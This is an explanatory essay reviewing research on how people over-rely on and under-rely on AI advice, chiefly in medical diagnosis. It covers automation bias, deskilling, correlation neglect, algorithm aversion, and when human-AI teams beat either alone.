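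Lack and colleagues ran no experiment, so their warning is a conjecture, though related tests lend it some support. They cite research in which most kinds of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In one study, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that the model must know something they didn't. In another, on skin conditions, explanations made laypeople more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. None of these studies isolates the effect of a chain of thought. Lack and colleagues also hold that language models don't understand meaning, but their warning doesn't depend on that, because even people who understand a subject can give a tidy but false account of how they reached a decision.

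The *effort of checking* may also matter. A radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is one reason AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. The experiments above did not vary how hard the advice was to check. Outside medicine, Lack and colleagues cite a finding that under 1% of people who see Google's AI-written search summaries click through to verify them. That fits the hypothesis, although skipping the check may be sensible when the summary is usually right and little depends on it.

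People sometimes fail to check AI output even when checking is easy and the stakes are high. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. Looking them up in a legal database would have exposed the problem in minutes. He did try to check, by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. His mistake was to treat a second answer from the same model as a second source. In 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide involving material invented by AI.

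*Diffused responsibility* is another possible cause of automation bias. A doctor who thinks of the AI as a colleague sharing the work may search less carefully, much as two people proofreading the same page may each count on the other. Veeva's copy of the registration for the Qazi trial lists it as a possible cause, but the trial's published outcomes measure accuracy, not how responsible the physicians felt. Dratsch suggested in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that people may be less biased if they feel accountable for their own decisions, but his experiment didn't vary accountability. In the eye-tracking study, readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had missed. They may have left part of the search to the AI, or they may have searched just as hard and taken the lack of a prompt as evidence that nothing was there.

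### Loss of skill

Relying on an AI could also make people worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to detect polyps. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without it in the three months after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

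The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload might explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed, which suggests that any extra misses were mostly of less dangerous growths.

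Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that randomized trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their control groups had already lost skill. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

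Later evidence doesn't clearly confirm the loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed one centre for three years and analysed 4,712 patients. Half of the centre's endoscopy rooms had AI. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived seemed to improve. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the evidence as inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found no gain or loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team wrote that the studies differ too much in length, population and method for firm conclusions. Budzyń and colleagues, answering critics, called their work "hypothesis-generating".

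Those critics also questioned whether a decline would matter. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, in which someone who no longer needs to watch every frame for polyps may focus instead on exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this reallocation dangerous only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

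If the loss is real, it could be hard to see in measures of reliance. In the earlier worked example, the person was right 80% of the time, and the AI was right in 69% of their disagreements. Suppose the person gets out of practice and drops to 70%. The AI is then right in 79% of disagreements, so the person has more reason to follow it. Each decision to follow the AI may be correct, but whenever the AI is switched off, the person will be wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%.

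### One error, many users

When many people rely on one model, their mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose two doctors are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated. Both are wrong at once in only 1% of cases, so a second opinion will usually expose a mistake. If both instead pass on the answer of one model that is wrong in 10% of cases, both are wrong at once in 10%, and the second opinion adds nothing. A patient who counts their agreement as extra evidence commits *correlation neglect*, the error of treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they rest on the same information.

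A shared fault can also go unnoticed for a long time. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn staff that a patient is developing sepsis, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

Staff couldn't have told from the low share of correct alerts that the model was poor, since only about 15% of alerts were correct even for the useful alarm in the first section's example. But an alert from that alarm raised the chance of sepsis about fifteenfold. The Epic model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without, so its alerts less than doubled the chance. A nurse who answers alerts one at a time would see mostly false alarms from either system. Telling the two systems apart requires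 data on many patients, including those who never triggered an alert.

A model can also repeat an error that counts as success by its own measure. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose work Sánchez reviews, examined a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future need from past health spending. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Each clinic saw only its own patients, so it had little chance of noticing the pattern.

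The same centralization makes a fault easier to fix once it is found, because correcting one model is faster than retraining thousands of doctors. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing spending with a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

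## What happens when people give AI judgment too little weight?

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a late 2025 experiment on urinary tract infections with 372 primary care physicians in Denmark. For each of six fictitious patients, the physicians estimated the chance of a bacterial infection from the symptoms and history, saw a diagnostic result, and then estimated it again. A randomly chosen group saw results from a dipstick, a familiar urine test. The others saw results from a hypothetical AI tool that used patients' records to predict what a laboratory would find. The researchers told both groups that their result would be positive for 80% of patients with an infection and negative for 60% of those without one.

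Two equally accurate results should change a physician's mind by the same amount. Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, but by only about 11 points, or 41% less, after an equally accurate AI result.

Most of this gap came from physicians who hardly used the AI. About 34% of those who saw the AI's results moved by less than three points in most of their cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick. The rest of the AI group responded to a positive AI result as strongly as the dipstick group did to a positive dipstick.

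Doubts about the AI's accuracy probably explain little of the gap. Physicians had some reason to think it was a poor test, since it was no more accurate than a dipstick alone even though its inputs included the dipstick result. But the gap was nearly as large among physicians whose earlier guesses of dipstick accuracy were lower than the figures they later saw for the AI.

The doctors who ignored the AI resembled the others in age, sex and quality of prescribing. They tended to work in clinics that held more consultations by phone and fewer by email or video. In written comments, they were more likely to express general distrust ("I don't trust AI yet") or to complain that they couldn't see how the tool worked. Nobody mentioned legal liability, probably because malpractice suits are extremely rare in Denmark. So these doctors seem to have discounted the AI without fearing blame for following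 it.

The physicians who did use the AI also missed that a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one. A positive result is twice as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones (80% against 40%), while a negative result is three times as common in uninfected patients as in infected ones (60% against 20%). The table uses the average responses that Huang and colleagues estimated to show how a physician who initially puts the chance of infection at 50% would react to each result.

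| Result | Correct new estimate | After a dipstick | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection. They had no such rule for the AI and couldn't work one out even though they knew its accuracy figures. As a result, they were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. After positive results, prescribing did not differ significantly between the two groups.

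### Both errors in one experiment

Huang and colleagues then showed the same physicians three more patients, this time with an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. They told some physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, and told the others that it hadn't. If it had, the dipstick result added little or no information beyond the AI result.

Suppose a physician thinks a patient has a 20% chance of infection. A positive result from the AI should raise this to 33%. If the AI has already used the dipstick result, seeing that the dipstick is positive should not change the estimate. A physician who treats the dipstick as new evidence will raise the estimate to about 41%, based on the accuracy figures that one group saw.

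The physicians showed correlation neglect, moving their estimates by almost the same amount whether or not the two results overlapped. If they had reasoned correctly, they would have moved their estimates 7.3 points less on average when the results overlapped. In similar low-risk cases, they prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often after seeing a positive AI result with a redundant positive dipstick as after the AI result alone.

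The physicians gave too little weight to the AI by itself and too much to the AI and dipstick together. Both errors led to more antibiotic prescriptions. Telling these physicians to trust AI more might fix the first error and worsen the second. Huang and colleagues suggest either incorporating the dipstick into the AI's result without showing it separately, or building an AI that supplies only information the physician lacks. The first option would be unpopular, since more than three-quarters of the physicians considered it important to see the dipstick.

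The physicians used the tool for only about 20 minutes and never learned whether their diagnoses were right, so behaviour may change with practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolisms. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was good or become less careful. Patient mortality didn't change, which fits either explanation.

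### Why good advice may not help

Radiologists made the same two errors in an experiment with a real AI. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the AI's estimated probability of disease, sometimes the patient's clinical history, and sometimes both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI, which saw only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Yet showing them its estimates did not improve their average accuracy, while showing them the clinical history did.

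The radiologists didn't ignore the AI, since its estimates drew theirs about 18% closer. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined evidence. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of disease, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale:

new log-odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

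Someone who reasons perfectly, and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading, gives a weight of 1 to both the AI (*b*) and their own reading (*d*). In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading.

But underweighting can't be the whole explanation. A person who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues show that whenever such a person changes a decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too. Underweighting alone can therefore lose some of the AI's benefit, but it can't make the person's decisions worse than they would be without the AI. These radiologists' decisions did get worse when the AI was unsure, which cancelled out their improvement when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

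Double-counting explains the harm. It means treating the AI's estimate as new evidence when it is based on the same X-ray the radiologist has already read. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. This is a reason to worry for someone who hasn't seen the X-ray. But a radiologist who has seen a suspicious shadow on it may already put the chance at 60%, and the AI's lower figure could be a reason to lower that estimate. A radiologist who double-counts will raise it instead, because 30% is higher than the 10% rate among all patients. Double-counting would push the radiologist in the wrong direction like this in 22.5% of the readings, and seeing the AI's estimate made those readings less accurate on average.

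This suggests that the best AI to advise a person may not be the most accurate one. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring says that a slightly weaker AI can sometimes help more if it was trained on information the person doesn't have.

### Which error costs more?

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Participants read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with its answer plus annotations on the image. Rejecting correct advice hurt their performance more than accepting incorrect advice, and they tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain. Annotations reduced these rejections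 and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

This ranking depends on how accurate the AI is. In the earlier example, the AI was right 90% of the time. Only the AI was right in 18 of 100 cases, and only the person was right in 8. If the person rejects the AI's advice in a third of those 18 cases and accepts it in half of those 8, they make 6 errors by trusting the AI too little and 4 by trusting it too much. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, only the AI is right in 14 cases and only the person is right in 24. With the same habits, the person then makes about 5 errors by trusting the AI too little and 12 by trusting it too much.

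The mix of cases also matters. If an AI flags 95% of scans with bleeding and 15% of those without, someone reading 1,000 scans, half of which show bleeding, will see 475 correct flags and 75 false ones. If only a tenth show bleeding, which is closer to what a hospital might see, the reader will see 95 correct flags and 135 false ones. The reader then has far fewer chances to reject good advice and more chances to accept bad advice.

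Some AI tools for head scans are less accurate than the people they advise. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports a study, led by Cody Savage of the University of Maryland, in which radiologists alone detected bleeding better than the AI alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *Residents outperform AI on intracranial hemorrhage detection* describes a similar result from Geneva, based on 2,153 scans. A radiologist who often overrules tools like these may be right to do so.

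In a larger set of experiments, rejecting good advice was also the more common error. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini combined results from over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic tasks. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI that was about 80% accurate, and then made a final decision. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

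Keeping one's own answer is often correct, though, and in two of the six tasks the AI was less accurate than the average participant. In one of these, a test on spinal X-rays, the specialists switched to the AI's answer in 44% of disagreements, more than in any other task. Only seven specialists took part, but their behaviour doesn't look like a general reluctance to follow AI advice.

Trying to stop people from relying on AI too much can make them rely on it too little. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested ways of presenting AI advice that might reduce over-reliance. These showed some promise but made under-reliance more likely, and overall performance stayed about the same.

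### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports an experiment from November and December 2023 in which 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily have been chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

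This result became a standard example of doctors wasting good advice, but it doesn't show that distrust was the cause. As Sánchez notes, the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, and the trial tested none of these explanations. The result is also consistent with a modest benefit from GPT-4.

Later trials found larger gains. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes one in which 92 physicians had to decide how to manage patients rather than diagnose them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, and they spent about two minutes longer on each case. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with ChatGPT-4o got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without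 it. Students may defer to AI more easily because they are less confident in their own first answer, although the trial didn't test this.

Changing how doctors and AI work together may also help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a separate assessment. The AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. Working with the AI thus closed 7 to 10 points of the 15-point gap between clinicians without AI and the AI alone, whereas in the 2023 trial it closed about 2 of 18. The comparison is rough because the trials used different cases and scoring, but it suggests that the 2023 result was partly due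 to how the physicians used the model, and that doctors can make better use of its advice.

### From clinical prediction to algorithm aversion

Psychologists knew that people underused formulas long before there were language models. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared trained professionals with simple statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as whether a student would do well or a prisoner would reoffend. There were 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one the statistical rule did about as well as the professionals or better.

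Meehl also recognized that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg, you would be right to ignore the formula, because it doesn't take broken legs into account. But people find too many exceptions of this kind. If professionals had overruled the formulas in Meehl's studies only when they had decisive information, they would have beaten them.

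In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term *algorithm aversion* for discounting advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the advice is at least as accurate as the alternative. In their experiments, people chose whether their bonus would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than the algorithm's.

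People lose good advice when they give up on an algorithm after one mistake, because every useful adviser makes mistakes. An algorithm that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten cases, so these people will probably abandon it quickly. There may be a fairly easy remedy. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* recounts that Dietvorst's team later found people became less averse to an imperfect algorithm if they had even a little control over its forecasts.

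Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. They asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice. People changed their estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. But this preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

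These findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and most of Logg's hadn't. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, offers a more general explanation. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer humans.

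When both conditions held, people favoured AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58% of the time in the first situation and 36% in the second. So the aversion to AI is stronger than the appreciation, but neither is overwhelming. Medicine seems likely to produce aversion even when an AI is very accurate, because patients usually want a doctor to treat them as individuals.

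The meta-analysis also found that people showed more appreciation in what they said than in what they did. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes another meta-analysis, in which people rated AI advice about as highly as human advice when they were only evaluating it but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. A survey in which patients praise an AI's advice may therefore overestimate how many of them would take it.

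Preferring human judgment is a mistake only if the AI's judgment is at least as good. Both meta-analyses measure what people prefer, so they can help predict when under-reliance will occur but can't show how much of it there is.

### Harms beyond a single decision

When people give good AI advice too little weight, others also lose some of the benefits. Unnecessary antibiotics help bacteria evolve resistance, which can harm people who never met the doctor or the patient. Uneven adoption could also widen gaps between clinics. In the Danish experiment, the physicians who used the AI tended to work in clinics that already used more technology, so patients at other clinics might miss the benefits of a good tool.

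People can also start ignoring warnings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians who dismissed alerts, and others whose trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as they should have expected. A hospital can look for this problem by recording what happens after each warning. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) similarly tracked how many visits ended with the tool's most serious warning, a red one, unresolved. An unresolved warning isn't necessarily a mistake, but if the rate is high, either the tool or the staff's response needs attention.

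Giving AI judgment too little weight can also lead people to prepare for weaker AI systems than the ones that exist. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

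Cryptographers usually measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work needed to break the key. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did no damage. But reviewers had found no serious flaw in two years, which would have reassured anyone who assumed that AI could not find what human experts had missed. If such a person had approved HAWK and an attacker had then used a similar model, every system relying on its signatures could have been at risk. Planners can underestimate AI in this way even if they never ask it for advice, and they are more likely to do so when tests miss what a model can do.

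### When is caution reasonable?

Caution can be reasonable when nobody has shown that a tool is reliable, and a doctor who ignores an untested AI hasn't necessarily made a bad decision just because the AI turns out to be right. But being unsure how reliable a tool is doesn't make it unreliable. If an AI is equally likely to be one that is right in 50% of disagreements or one that is right in 90%, it has a 70% chance of being right in the first disagreement, and the threshold rule applies to that 70%. When a tool's reliability is uncertain, testing it makes more sense than continuing to ignore it.

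This defence works fairly well for Goh's trial, because physicians in 2023 had little evidence about how well GPT-4 could diagnose. It also applies to studies, such as Cabitza's, that count every rejection of correct advice as under-reliance, because a sensible reader who doesn't yet know how good an AI is will reject some correct advice.

Doubt about the AI only partly excuses the Danish physicians. Huang and colleagues told them how accurate it was and asked them to assume that it had clinical approval, though a doctor might still doubt the figures for an unfamiliar tool. General doubt can't explain why the physicians who used the AI trusted its positive results fully and its negative ones too little. Fear of missing an infection might explain this difference. Huang and colleagues reject that explanation because positive and negative results shifted physicians' judgments by almost equal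 amounts, which suggests that physicians treated the two as equally informative. But a fear of the right strength would produce the same pattern, so their argument isn't conclusive. Physicians also counted the dipstick result twice, which neither doubt nor fear would justify.

The defence is weaker for the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment. They had seen data on the AI's performance and fifty examples of its output, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate. The defence fails for Dietvorst's participants who had watched the algorithm outperform the person and still bet on the person.

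Caution is a reason to test a signature scheme like HAWK with AI. A standards body that doubts AI can break a scheme should still have someone try before approving it, because an attacker might try the same thing.

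## Does giving a human the final say reduce both errors?

A common way to address both errors is to have the AI advise and a person decide, in the hope that the person will accept good advice and reject bad advice. This works only if the person can tell the two apart, and the more accurate the AI is, the better the person has to be at it.

In the earlier example, the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. Out of 100 cases, there are 18 where only the AI is right and 8 where only the person is right. Suppose the person keeps their own answer in 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. They spoil about four of the AI's correct answers and fix about five of its mistakes, so together they get about 91 cases right, slightly more than the AI's 90. To beat the AI, the person has to reject its wrong advice at more than 2.25 times the rate at which they reject its right advice (18 divided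 by 8).

Now suppose the AI is right 99% of the time and the person behaves as before. The person has almost no mistakes left to fix but still rejects a fifth of the correct advice, so together they get fewer than 96 cases in 100 right. For the pair to beat this AI, the person would have to be almost 25 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice. The pair still does far better than the person alone, who would get 80 right, so the arrangement would look like a success in a study that compared it only with unaided people.

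### Better than the person, worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on systems that predate today's language models. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

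People and AI together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People correctly identified 55% of hotel reviews as real or fake on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% on their own and 90% with help, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Assuming the people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, when only one of the two was right, people with help chose the right answer for about 86% of bird pictures but only 60% of hotel reviews. Always following the AI would have been right for 69% of those reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that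 people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

Comparing a human-AI combination with whichever of the two does better alone is a demanding test, because researchers know which one that is only after the study. A hospital that has never tested an AI on its own patients doesn't know which is better. Until it does, a combination that is never the worst option may be a reasonable choice.

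The shortfall persists with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The exact size of the shortfall is uncertain because the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. But the two analyses share almost no studies, and both found a shortfall.

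### People who never learn the answer

Participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and were never told the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

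With feedback, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations), and without it slightly worse (by 0.17). Neither figure differs clearly from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers. The combination then did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out which ones to believe.

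The evidence for this is thin. The gain of 0.30 comes from 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No experiment varied feedback alone, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Feedback also doesn't guarantee learning. The doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* saw every patient's outcome immediately and still misjudged the drug. In a real clinic, doctors often learn the outcome months later or not at all.

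### How good advice can make a decision worse

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a model by Saurabh Amin and colleagues, most of them at MIT, splits the effect of advice into two parts:

improvement from advice = value of what the AI adds − cost of combining it badly

The value of the AI's advice is how much it would improve the decisions of a perfect reasoner who already knew what the person knows. The person's actual decisions may fall short of that reasoner's. If the shortfall is larger than the value of the advice, the person would decide better without the AI.

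An AI that looks weak on its own can add a lot to a person's judgment. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%, which may be enough to justify treatment. But if both read the same X-ray, the second flag adds little, and a doctor who treats it as independent will be far too confident.

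The model measures this overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. It assumes the person commits correlation neglect, treating all of the AI's information as new. The table applies the model's formulas to someone who is estimating a quantity, such as the length of a hospital stay, and who already has two-thirds of the AI's information. The numbers are average squared errors, so lower is better. Someone with only general background knowledge would score 1.00, and the person working alone scores 0.50.

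| AI's information compared with the person's | AI alone | Person who double-counts, with AI | Perfect reasoner, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| A quarter more | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

With the weak AI, the person does slightly worse than they would alone. With the equal AI, they score higher than either would alone. With the stronger AI, they improve further, but still do worse than the AI alone. A perfect reasoner does best in every row of the table.

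If less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, its advice always helps a person who counts the shared information twice. In this example, if more than three-quarters overlaps, any AI good enough to help this person is also good enough to replace them. In the model, an AI that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with a person who keeps double-counting.

That conclusion holds only if people don't learn and double-counting is their only mistake. The Danish physicians also gave the AI too little weight when they saw only its output. The practical implication of the model is to train AI on what people tend to miss and to show them which of the AI's evidence they haven't already seen.

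### Do explanations help people choose?

An intervention that only changes how often people follow advice will reduce one error and increase the other. To reduce both, it has to help people choose when to follow the advice, which lowers discrimination loss. Experimenters can test for this by checking whether people do better when the AI is wrong without doing worse when it is right.

Explanations failed this test in an experiment at a Chinese teaching hospital, reported in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The 257 medical students each worked through 15 cases, choosing among five drugs by dividing 100 points between them. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, along with its reasoning for half the students, and divided the points again. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions without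 it.

Explanations raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. They made students more certain of their answers even when the AI was wrong. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model's explanations sound equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong, whereas a person who is unsure tends to hesitate.

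Because the AI was usually right, explanations still raised accuracy by about 3.3 points on average. By the threshold rule, they were worth giving unless a point lost to wrong advice did more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a point gained from right advice did good. In prescribing, the harm could well be that large. The experiment suggests that explanations worked mainly by making the advice more persuasive, but it doesn't show that they are bad.

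Showing the AI's uncertainty did not solve the problem. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered students' scores by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 with the probabilities. Khanna and colleagues think a persuasive explanation gave students false certainty despite the stated probabilities, but the experiment didn't test that directly.

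Expertise seems to make AI explanations safer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study, led by Orson Xu, of nearly 800 people who used an AI to diagnose skin conditions. For laypeople, the language model's explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those are percentage points, explanations help laypeople on average only when the AI is right more than 62% of the time. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI justified bad advice convincingly, though medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence.

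The form of the explanation matters too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each reviewed 20 real cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of alternative diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice.

### Warning people about particular cases

Marking doubtful answers addresses the choice more directly. Qazi, Ali and colleagues had shown in an earlier trial that trained physicians still followed planted errors, and then tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy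 rating with a red, yellow or green light. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, but an overall score doesn't show whether the physicians got better at choosing which advice to follow or just became more suspicious of all of it. General suspicion can raise scores when half the cases contain errors, but it would lower them in a clinic where most advice is right. The trial also combined the benchmark figure with the lights, so the gain could have come from either.

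Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot, because the three rating models had no particular tendency to make the errors the researchers inserted. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one and show a green light. Agreement among all four models would then give a physician only slightly more evidence than ChatGPT's answer alone.

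Models can also be wrong about how unusual a case is. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models assigned the same numerical confidence to recommendations for patients in unfamiliar contexts as to those for textbook cases. A confidence signal needs testing on patients like these, because doctors most need a warning in such cases.

### Who should answer first?

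People can also form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In Xu's study, both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when its suggestion came first. Whether the extra deference is harmful depends on how good the AI is.

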